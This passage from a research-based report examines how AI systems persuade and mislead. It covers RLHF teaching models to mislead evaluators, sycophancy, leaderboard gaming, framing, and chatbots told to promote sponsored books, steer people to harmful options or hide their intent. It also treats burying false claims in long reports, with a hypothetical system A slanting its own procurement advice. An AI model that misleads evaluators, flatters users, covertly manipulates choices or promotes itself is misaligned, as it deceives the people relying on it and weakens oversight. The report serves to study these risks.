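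*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that the length of a chatbot's answers did not predict how persuasive they were. But in that experiment, length varied as a by-product of other changes to the chatbot, whereas Steyvers and colleagues varied it deliberately. Steyvers and colleagues also measured a different outcome, readers' confidence that an answer was correct, which can increase without readers changing their minds about what to do.

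*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's incorrect answers as well as its correct ones, even though an explanation can give the reader something to check. When the model was wrong, participants answered correctly only 17.2% of the time if it gave an explanation, less often than if it gave none.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether the kind of explanation matters. They gave high-school graduates eight science and mathematics problems that most could not solve, with AI answers of which half were wrong, and paid a bonus for each correct judgement of an answer. The reported results imply these acceptance rates:

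| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

The one-sided argument mainly made people more willing to accept answers. It improved their judgement slightly overall, because acceptance rose more for correct answers than for wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance.

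Providers could instead display how confident the model is, but users may misread the figure. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, some of whom took a percentage next to a chatbot's answer as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the proportion of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to.

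### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually involves a second model, which learns to predict people's ratings. The main model then learns to produce answers that the second model predicts people will rate highly. If A's provider trained it this way on doctors' ratings of its letters, and the doctors were too busy to open the patients' notes, the training would reward letters that looked complete.

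*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on an imperfect measure of approval taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong, in both question answering and programming. To test whether the imperfect measure was the cause, the researchers also trained a model with a perfect one, which rewarded only correct answers or programs that passed every test. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident and also better at judging when to be confident. On the question-answering task, where the reward depended only on the answer and not the explanation, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked its answers as "unsure". A buyer comparing the two models by their explanations might well have preferred the misleading one.

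The models in that experiment are now old, but later work has found similar pressures and behaviour. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that human raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct, and that models trained to predict ratings tend to favour certainty over accuracy. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after a public backlash over its sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues think training for immediate user satisfaction has probably already made models more likely to appease users.

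Newer models still respond to cues about what the user wants to hear. In one of Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini gave feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems. When the user said they really liked the work, the feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that showed a difference. Instructions to put accuracy first reduced this to 65%, so a provider can reduce the tendency without retraining the model. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in sycophancy among models released since 2024. Unlike the 2024 experiment, neither study isolates the effect of training on approval, so other parts of the training may also contribute to sycophancy.

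### Public rankings

Buyers who distrust personal impressions can consult a public ranking, but one of the best known, Chatbot Arena, is based on visitors' impressions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a visitor types a request, receives answers from two models whose names are hidden, and votes for the better one. The site combines these votes into a score for each model.

The method resembles the rating of chess players. It assumes that each model has an underlying strength and looks for the set of scores that best fits the record of wins and losses. On the usual scale, if model A has score R_A and model B has score R_B, the probability that A wins a vote is

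1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

Two models with equal scores each win half the votes, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64%. A highly ranked model may therefore be only slightly preferred to its rivals, since a 10-point lead wins only about 51% of votes.

Hiding the models' names prevents voters from favouring a brand, but they can still favour an agreeable or confident answer. They usually can't check it any better than the participants in the experiments above could. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* also warns that providers may fit their models to the formats and subjects that are popular on the site. These may not include, for example, letters about hospital patients.

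*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) alleged that Chatbot Arena let a few favoured providers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. It named Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries.

Selective publication can raise a model's score without improving the model. Suppose a provider enters ten identical copies of a model, each with a true score of 1,300. Because the votes are a limited sample, some copies will score above 1,300 and others below. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the provider could publish a score of about 1,331 for a 1,300-point model. A competitor that enters only one copy does not get this advantage.

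In simulations, *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. It also reports tests on the real site, where entering even a few private versions gave a large advantage, including when the versions were identical or nearly so. When versions really differ, some of the gain is legitimate, because the provider has found and released a version that voters like better. But the published score will still tend to be too high if it includes the votes the provider used to pick that version.

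The site's operators accepted some of the criticisms and said they planned to address them, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. They also said that some of the paper's numbers were wrong and that it misdescribed how the ranking works. Some of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which sells its own models and so also had a stake in the ranking. The dispute concerns the site's practices up to early 2025. A buyer using a current ranking should check its rules on private testing and whether providers can withdraw a poor result.

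### Trust based on a track record

Trust in an AI system is warranted to the extent that it depends on how well the system works. If a system that writes medical letters began to omit more allergies, warranted trust in it would fall. Trust that comes from its courteous agreement or confident style would stay the same, and trust based on last year's ranking would also stay the same for a while.

In Warren and colleagues' large experiment, the effect of confidence indicators and sources disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. This suggests that people stop relying on surface signs when they have better evidence. The participants were given that evidence, but the hospital would have to produce it.

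A hospital could compare how often systems A and B make serious errors by having doctors check a random sample of letters against the patients' notes, without knowing which system wrote each letter. Serious errors are rare, so the sample would have to be large. If 3% of A's letters and 1.5% of B's contained one, the doctors would need to check about 1,500 letters from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They would also have to repeat at least some of this work whenever a provider replaced the underlying model, because the earlier results would describe the old one. A staff satisfaction survey would cost far less, but staff could prefer the more agreeable system even if it made twice as many serious errors.

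## Framing, selective emphasis and emotional pressure

Suppose the hospital has run a careful trial and nobody disputes the results. Doctors found a serious error in 3% of system A's letters and 1.5% of system B's. The hospital sends 20,000 letters a year. The two systems cost the same to run, but switching to B would cost a one-off £60,000. The procurement manager asks A to write a two-page paper for the committee that will decide. A can argue for either system without stating anything false.

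Framing means presenting facts in a way that makes one conclusion more attractive. The trial result alone can be described accurately in several ways. B halves the rate of serious errors, which means 300 fewer faulty letters a year. Equally, B lowers the rate by 1.5 percentage points, raises the share of letters without a serious error from 97% to 98.5%, and prevents one serious error for every 67 letters. "Halves" will probably impress the committee more than "1.5 percentage points".

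The choice of criteria can decide the result before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose A scores 5 out of 5 for compatibility with the hospital's software and 2 for accuracy, while B scores 2 and 5, so each totals 7. If the paper splits compatibility into record formats, staff logins and training, and each system keeps its compatibility score on all three, A wins 17 to 11. The order of the criteria may also matter, since some committee members will read the first page more carefully than the second.

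A paper also presents gains and losses relative to a reference point. Compared with what the hospital has now, B costs £60,000 and brings a modest improvement. Compared with what B would deliver, keeping A means 300 extra faulty letters every year. People tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so the committee's choice may depend on which of these the paper describes as the loss. It would be more useful to tell the committee that, in the first year, the hospital would pay £200 for each faulty letter it avoided.

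A paper can also favour A by omitting facts, such as A's own outages in the earlier example, or by setting a default that benefits A. If it recommends renewing A's contract unless the committee asks for more work, a committee that runs out of time keeps A. With the opposite default, running out of time would favour B.

Every paper has to put something first and leave something out, so the test is again whether A's choices give the committee a worse basis for its decision.

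Health officials respond to such choices. For *Evidence based purchasing* (1995), Fahey, Griffiths and Peters sent a questionnaire to 182 members of English health authorities, which at the time decided what services to fund locally. The questionnaire presented the results of two health programmes, one of them breast screening, in four equivalent ways. Members were more willing to fund both programmes when they saw the relative reduction in risk ("halves") than when they saw the absolute reduction, the share of patients who stayed well, or the number of patients who must be treated for one to benefit. The effect was larger for breast screening, where the outcome is rarer. That makes sense, because halving a very small risk, such as the risk of a serious error in a letter, sounds impressive but changes the absolute figure very little.

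Patients react similarly. According to *What do we know about communicating risk?*, a review of this research, patients rarely refused treatment for high blood pressure when they saw its benefit as a relative reduction in risk, but 23% refused when they saw the absolute reduction. People wrote the frames in these studies, but more recent experiments have tested texts written by AI.

### AI summaries

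*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of selective emphasis when no facts are added. The researchers showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of twelve search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four results stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. For most participants, the page also included a 100-word summary of the results by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The control group saw the results without a summary.

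Summaries of benefits made attitudes more favourable by 0.38 points on a six-point scale, and summaries of harms made them less favourable by 0.40. These effects are small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but they occurred with the balanced results on the same page. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either, though this difference may be due to chance. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top had a further small effect on attitudes only, so the summary's content seems to have mattered more than its position. Participants could not open the results and answered the questions straight away, so the effect might fade with further reading.

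A slant can also arise without instructions. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) asked 1,912 Americans to read texts about a general strike and a student protest movement, taken from Wikipedia or written by GPT-4o. All the AI texts were factually accurate. On a scale where 5 is extremely liberal, people who read GPT-4o's default texts averaged 3.57 on related political questions, compared with 3.47 for Wikipedia's readers. The average was 3.67 when the researchers prompted the model to take a liberal perspective and 3.36 when they prompted a conservative one. The effect of the default texts is small, was tested on two events, and could partly reflect a slant in Wikipedia. Still, it suggests that a hospital could receive a slanted paper from A even if A's provider had never asked for one. In *Frame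 In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared 27 models and found that their news summaries often contained more framing than summaries written by people.

One study of shoppers found a much larger effect, but it is weak evidence about ordinary summaries. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that models changed the sentiment of a text in 26% of their summaries. When the researchers asked 70 people whether they would buy various products, people said yes in 84% of cases after reading an AI summary of a review and 52% after reading the original. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers had picked summaries that drastically changed the review's tone, for instance from negative to positive. In an earlier version of the work, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That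 Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), such reversals made up only about 1 to 2% of summaries of Amazon reviews. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would make people less likely to buy.

AI advice can also protect people from framing. The Behavioural Insights Team, in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), gave 3,793 adults in the UK and US four scenarios designed to provoke well-known errors. These errors included the sunk-cost error (persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it) and the decoy effect (adding an inferior option makes one of the others look better). AI advice reduced some errors, depending on the error and on how the advice was designed. A hospital inclined to keep A because of past spending might therefore decide better after asking a model, perhaps even A itself.

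### A chatbot that promotes books

Unlike a fixed summary, a chatbot can ask what someone wants and adapt its presentation to the answer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers in the US to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software secretly picked a random fifth of the displayed books to be "sponsored". Sponsored books were therefore as good as the others on average, and people who ignored the promotion would have chosen one about 20% of the time.

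Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions and what participants knew about the promotion:

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
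| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference. Telling the chatbot to persuade users added 34 percentage points, and the results were similar for all five models.

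Participants said whether the system had steered them and, if so, towards which books. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no steering. When the chatbot was told to persuade, without labels or concealment, only 22% of participants reported any steering, but 80% of the books those participants named were sponsored.

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a reduction of around 12 points, so labels may help somewhat. Still, more than half the participants chose a sponsored book. The detection score also stayed low for people who saw labels throughout, perhaps because some of them did not count open promotion as bias.

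Salvi and colleagues sorted what the chatbots wrote into eleven strategies, six for promoting a book and five for making one less appealing. When told to persuade, the models used superlatives or emotional language for nearly all sponsored books and hardly any others. They also linked sponsored books to the user's stated tastes far more often, and more often made plausible claims about their reception that the catalogue didn't support. Demonstrably false claims were rare. The models added caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 percentage points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

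Criticising the unsponsored books was the best predictor of people choosing a sponsored one. They were about 21 percentage points more likely to do so if the model attached caveats only to unsponsored books than if it treated all books alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for links to the user's tastes. Praise for sponsored books had no detectable relationship with people's choices, but the models used it so consistently that there was little variation to analyse. These are correlations. The models chose their tactics as each conversation developed, so a participant who already liked a sponsored book may have led the model to dismiss the rest.

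When the researchers told the models to hide their intent, the models described the unsponsored books more fully and made fewer links to users' tastes. Participants chose sponsored books less often, and these and other changes in tactics accounted for just over half of the drop. The models still persuaded many more people than placement alone did, and very few participants could identify what the models had promoted.

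Similarly, the hospital's paper might have three paragraphs on A's features and one sentence on B's, followed by a remark that B's long-term costs are uncertain, though every statement could be true.

To find out how much people valued their choices, the researchers offered them $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced genuine conviction. But most participants in every condition took the dollar, even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so they may have had little conviction about their choices.

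The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion conditions, by 3 points with the neutral chatbot and by an insignificant 1 point with the search page. In the persuasion conditions, roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book changed their minds. The others had no strong reason to do so, since the sponsored books were no worse than the rest.

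### When the promoted option is worse

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could talk people into bad choices. They gave 233 people invented scenarios with four options, one designed to be the best. In the financial scenarios, participants chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop to suit a stated budget and needs. The worse options were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, an expensive one with unnecessary features, and one with a low initial price but subscription fees that would eventually exceed the budget. Other participants considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend, where the best option was to deal with the problem actively and the others involved withdrawal, venting or self-blame.

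Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. A neutral version had instructions to help the participant. A manipulative version had a hidden scoring rule that gave it 100 points for steering the participant to one particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and none for the best. A second manipulative version had the same rule and a list of established psychological tactics. The researchers also gave all three versions the participant's personality test results.

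| Version of the model | Switched to a harmful option, financial | Switched to a harmful option, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden scoring rule | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden scoring rule and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 35.8%, for the neutral version in the financial scenarios, but the gap between the neutral and manipulative versions is large either way. The neutral version moved people to the best financial option in 32% of cases, while the manipulative versions did so in about 5%. Still, more than a quarter of financial decisions got worse after a conversation with the neutral version, which was supposed to help.

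The list of tactics made no detectable difference to people's choices, which shows that a provider would not need expertise in psychology to make a model manipulative. Tactics may still matter, because the version without the list was also instructed to consider the user's vulnerabilities and could devise its own tactics.

Most participants described the manipulative versions as helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13% of those who talked to the version without the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive unprompted, compared with 29% of those who talked to the version with it. The extra tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective. Participants had nothing to lose from a bad choice, which may have made them easier to persuade than people spending their own money.

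### Manipulative tactics and hidden goals

In a much larger study, Akbulut and colleagues examined the difference between having a goal and using manipulative tactics. Their 10,101 participants, in the UK, the US and India, considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Others talked to a version that had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive anyone or invent information, and was not instructed to manipulate. The control group read one-sided cards.

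A second model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, blaming an out-group, and casting doubt on other people or institutions as sources of information. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% from the model with only a hidden goal.

The hidden goal probably caused many of the cues in the second group. In conversations with simulated users, 22.3% of replies contained a cue when the model had a hidden goal, compared with 1.9% when its task was to help the user decide. All these counts are approximate, because the checking model correctly judged 95% of a set of clear examples but only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult ones.

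The effects on participants differed much less than the counts. The first three rows of this table show the share of people who changed sides among those who initially disagreed with the cards or the model. The percentages follow from the study's published counts and odds ratios.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on the policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
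| Changed preferred investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Agreed to sign a petition on the policy | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Invested part of a real bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Gave up part of a bonus for the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On policy and investments, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, and the differences between the two versions could be due to chance. On supplements, only the model told to manipulate did better than the cards. Participants found the model repetitive and not very knowledgeable on this subject. The supplement cards were also written as user reviews, and they persuaded people more than the cards on the other subjects did. People's behaviour changed less than their opinions. For example, the policy conversations had no clear effect on donations to a campaign group, and people who invested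 their bonus backed the strategy they had settled on, which was not always the one the model had promoted.

On policy, the model told to manipulate used manipulative cues more than three times as often but had little or no more success. One possible reason is that different cues have opposite effects, which a combined count would hide. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in conversations that blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. However, these correlations do not show that the cues caused the differences. A model might appeal to fear when someone is already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is. Both versions of the model also argued for one side throughout, and those arguments may account for most of the persuasion.

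Emotional pressure can also be pleasant. When Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o their list of tactics, it appealed to pleasure in 46% of its replies about emotional problems and 30% of its replies about purchases. It tried to make users feel guilty in only 5% and 2%, respectively. A version of A that behaved similarly would more often tell the manager how smoothly the next year could go than warn of lost patient records. An auditor who searched A's replies only for threats and false deadlines would miss these appeals.

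Few participants seem to have recognised that the model was working towards a goal. In the policy and investment conversations, participants rated it an average of 3.5 to 3.7 out of 5 for offering a balanced and objective perspective. Those whose model had been told to manipulate rated it only slightly lower than the others did.

### From choosing a book to choosing an AI system

The eBook study most resembles an adoption decision of these experiments, because people picked one product from many on a chatbot's advice. It is good evidence that current models can redirect such a choice when instructed to, and a provider with a stake in the sale could give that instruction. It is not evidence that they do so unprompted. One chatbot only had to show sponsored books first, and it described them in almost the same style as the others. The models were also not promoting themselves. A hospital manager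 who knows that A is one of the candidates might read A's advice more sceptically than someone asking about novels.

Choosing a novel is also mostly a matter of taste. If two books look equally appealing, a little enthusiasm from a chatbot can be enough to decide between them, and nobody can show that the choice was wrong. The hospital, by contrast, can count errors in letters. It can also ask B's provider to respond to A's paper, whereas Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere. The whole experiment took participants about eleven minutes, and they paid nothing for the book. The online publication ProMarket describes an experiment with more realistic spending, in which 265 people had €15 each to buy clothing on Amazon. Those who used conversational AI tended to spend more without getting better products, but €15 is still far less than the value of a hospital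 contract.

These differences probably make a hospital harder to sway than a reader of eBooks, but some features of institutions make them easier to sway. The evidence about an AI system is long and technical, so omissions are harder to spot than in a description of a novel. A committee offers less protection than its size suggests if all its members rely on the same two pages. The health authority members in Fahey and colleagues' study made funding decisions as part of their role, yet they were still affected by whether they saw a relative or an absolute figure.

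The eBook result is most likely to apply at the start of a purchase, when one employee asks a chatbot which five of forty products to consider. Like the participants, that employee faces a long list of unfamiliar options, spends a few minutes on the question and may not have to justify the answer. If the employee leaves B off the shortlist, the committee may never compare its error rate with A's.

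## Persuading with more information than people can check

A committee that distrusts a two-page paper can ask for a fuller one. System A could write sixty pages in a few minutes, covering error rates, outages, security, prices and other hospitals' experience with both systems. The committee would have more evidence, but also more claims than it had time to check.

Researchers measure detail as information density, the number of claims in a conversation or text that someone could check against outside sources. Information overload occurs when readers have more information than they can process in the time available. High density does not always cause overload, since an expert with a free week may read a dense sixty-page text and be better informed for it.

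### What makes a model persuasive

The largest study of information density is about politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, assigned 76,977 UK adults to conversations with 19 models, which argued for set positions on 707 political issues. The researchers measured shifts in agreement on a 0-to-100 scale, against a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant:

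| Change | Effect on persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | +1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | +3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | +2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies (commercial models) | +0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | +2.3 |
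| Giving the model information about the participant | +0.4 |

For comparison, the average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. The two versions of GPT-4o differed in post-training, the later stage of training, when developers shape how a model answers. The researchers trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict which draft reply would change the participant's mind most. With this second model choosing its replies, a small Llama model that fits on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. So a provider would not need the largest model to persuade people.

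The researchers also tried instructions based on theories of persuasion. Telling the model to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out their views at length before arguing, worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best.

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also led them to make more factual claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion that the researchers' changes produced, and for 75% among models with only their developers' post-training, with or without the draft-picking method. These are correlations,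 and an instruction to use evidence also changes a model's tone and choice of arguments, so the extra claims may not explain all of the added persuasion.

The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. A model with web search rated 81% of all claims as accurate, and its ratings of a sample closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the version of the study accepted by *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points. Those combinations produced 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

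The false claims seem to have been a by-product of saying more, not the reason the models were persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it did not become more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. A provider could therefore unintentionally make A less truthful by rewarding it for persuading people.

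AI systems may now make more claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the same persuasion instructions on 60 of the same issues and counted 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the earlier study. The increase is most likely due to its use of a newer model, but the paper did not compare models directly.

### AI against expert persuaders

If volume is what makes models persuasive, they should beat even very skilled people, who cannot type as fast. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, the partner argued for one of ten UK policies, and a control group chatted with a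 model about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders had strong incentives to do well. Some had won their places in a tournament of 1,154 online workers. Another 56 were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win a £1,000 prize. The professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

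| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (percentage points) | AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

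The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Its lead over the coached world-class debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, so its advantage had come from being able to say more. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only about half as much.

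*This House Debates AI* found a similar balance in formal debates. An older model, Llama 3.1 405B, won 51.2% of 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. The raters judged who had won, which doesn't show whether they changed their own minds.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Their partner was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

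Most of these effects faded. When the researchers recontacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Fading would protect the hospital only if the committee waited several months before signing a contract.

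All these conversations were typed exchanges between strangers. A salesperson for system B who has known the procurement manager for years and can visit the hospital might do much better against A than the canvassers did.

Giving people more facts also does not always make them more likely to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which models tried to get people to sign real petitions. In the first, telling a model to give information about the issue increased support for the petition more than other instructions did, but raised signing by about the same amount (12 percentage points, against 13 for the others). In the second, the same strategy raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, the least of eight strategies, while a combination of all of them raised it by 23.7. Opinions changed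 mostly among people who had not supported the cause, and behaviour changed mostly among those who already did. A detailed report might therefore be better at persuading a committee member who doubts A than at getting a signature from a committee that already prefers A.

### Better evidence or too much to check

Suppose A gives a committee member 37 claims instead of 12, and the member changes their mind. The 37 claims may make a stronger case, in which case the member has been rationally persuaded. But the member may instead have worse grounds for choosing, because there were too many claims to check and they accepted some false or misleading ones that they would have rejected in a shorter conversation.

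The experiment that slowed the AI down cannot separate these explanations, because cutting 37 claims to 12 both removed evidence and made checking easier. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, much as readers trusted longer explanations more.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that facts themselves persuade. In the first of its two experiments, a model tried to talk 1,290 US adults out of a conspiracy theory they believed. The usual version lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, while a version told to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered it by only 3.8. A version told to be brief wrote half as many words and made 18 claims per conversation instead of 26, but worked at least as well as the usual version, lowering belief by 13.8 points.

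If overload caused most of the persuasive effect, the brief version should have been less persuasive. But the comparison could reliably detect only a difference larger than half the usual effect. Eighteen claims is also far more than most people could check during a chat, so the brief version may have caused overload too.

Models can be just as persuasive when the evidence is bad. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a model argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. About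 a quarter of the claims for the theories were false, compared with 12% of those against. Participants nonetheless rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and said they contained more new information.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were poor at noticing falsehoods in the debater experiments, too. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

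These results show that people accept claims they haven't checked, but not that the number of claims is the reason. Someone who has no way to look things up might believe a single false claim as readily as one among thirty. The AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue, which fits both explanations, because such people have more to learn and are less able to spot mistakes. The follow-up survey is slight evidence against overload. Opinions that people form without much scrutiny tend to fade faster, but at least as large a share of the AI's effect lasted as of the slower human persuaders' effect.

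An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the amount of evidence independently of people's ability to check it. Managers could choose between A and B after reading a report of 20 or 200 claims. Some reports of each length would include five false claims in A's favour, and the others would give the correct facts instead. Half the managers would have an hour to check what they could. The other half would get the same reports, but independent checkers would have marked every claim true or false.

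If the false claims swayed more managers in the long report than in the short one, and the checkers' marks removed that difference, overload would be the cause. If the additional true claims still swayed managers after the checkers had confirmed them, the managers would be responding to the evidence. Another version of the long report, with 180 extra claims that were true but irrelevant to the choice, would show whether managers were merely impressed by its length.

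Even perfect checking of this kind would miss the selective use of true information. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate information, it raised belief by 4.6 points, down from 11.9 without that instruction. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model would not argue for the theory. In the rest, it was still somewhat persuasive, and most of what it said was true but selectively presented. A's report could likewise pass a check of every sentence and still leave out the trial in which B made fewer errors.

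### A report with 200 claims

Suppose A's full report makes 200 claims, five of which are false and favour A. A reviewer at the hospital has time to check 20. She picks them at random and recognises any false claim she checks.

She will miss all five if they are all among the 180 claims she leaves unchecked. The chance that the first false claim is among those 180 is 180 out of 200. If it is, 179 unchecked places remain among the other 199, so the chance for the second is 179 out of 199, and so on. The chance of missing all five is therefore

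(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) × (176/196) ≈ 0.59.

More often than not, she will find nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim, she would have to check 90 claims. At 15 minutes each, that would take over 22 hours instead of five, and she would probably still miss some of the false ones.

The length of the report makes a large difference here. If A had put the same five false claims in a report of only 40 claims, checking 20 would miss all five with a probability of

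(20/40) × (19/39) × (18/38) × (17/37) × (16/36) ≈ 0.02.

By adding 160 true claims, deliberately or not, A raises the chance that its false ones go unnoticed from 2% to 59%.

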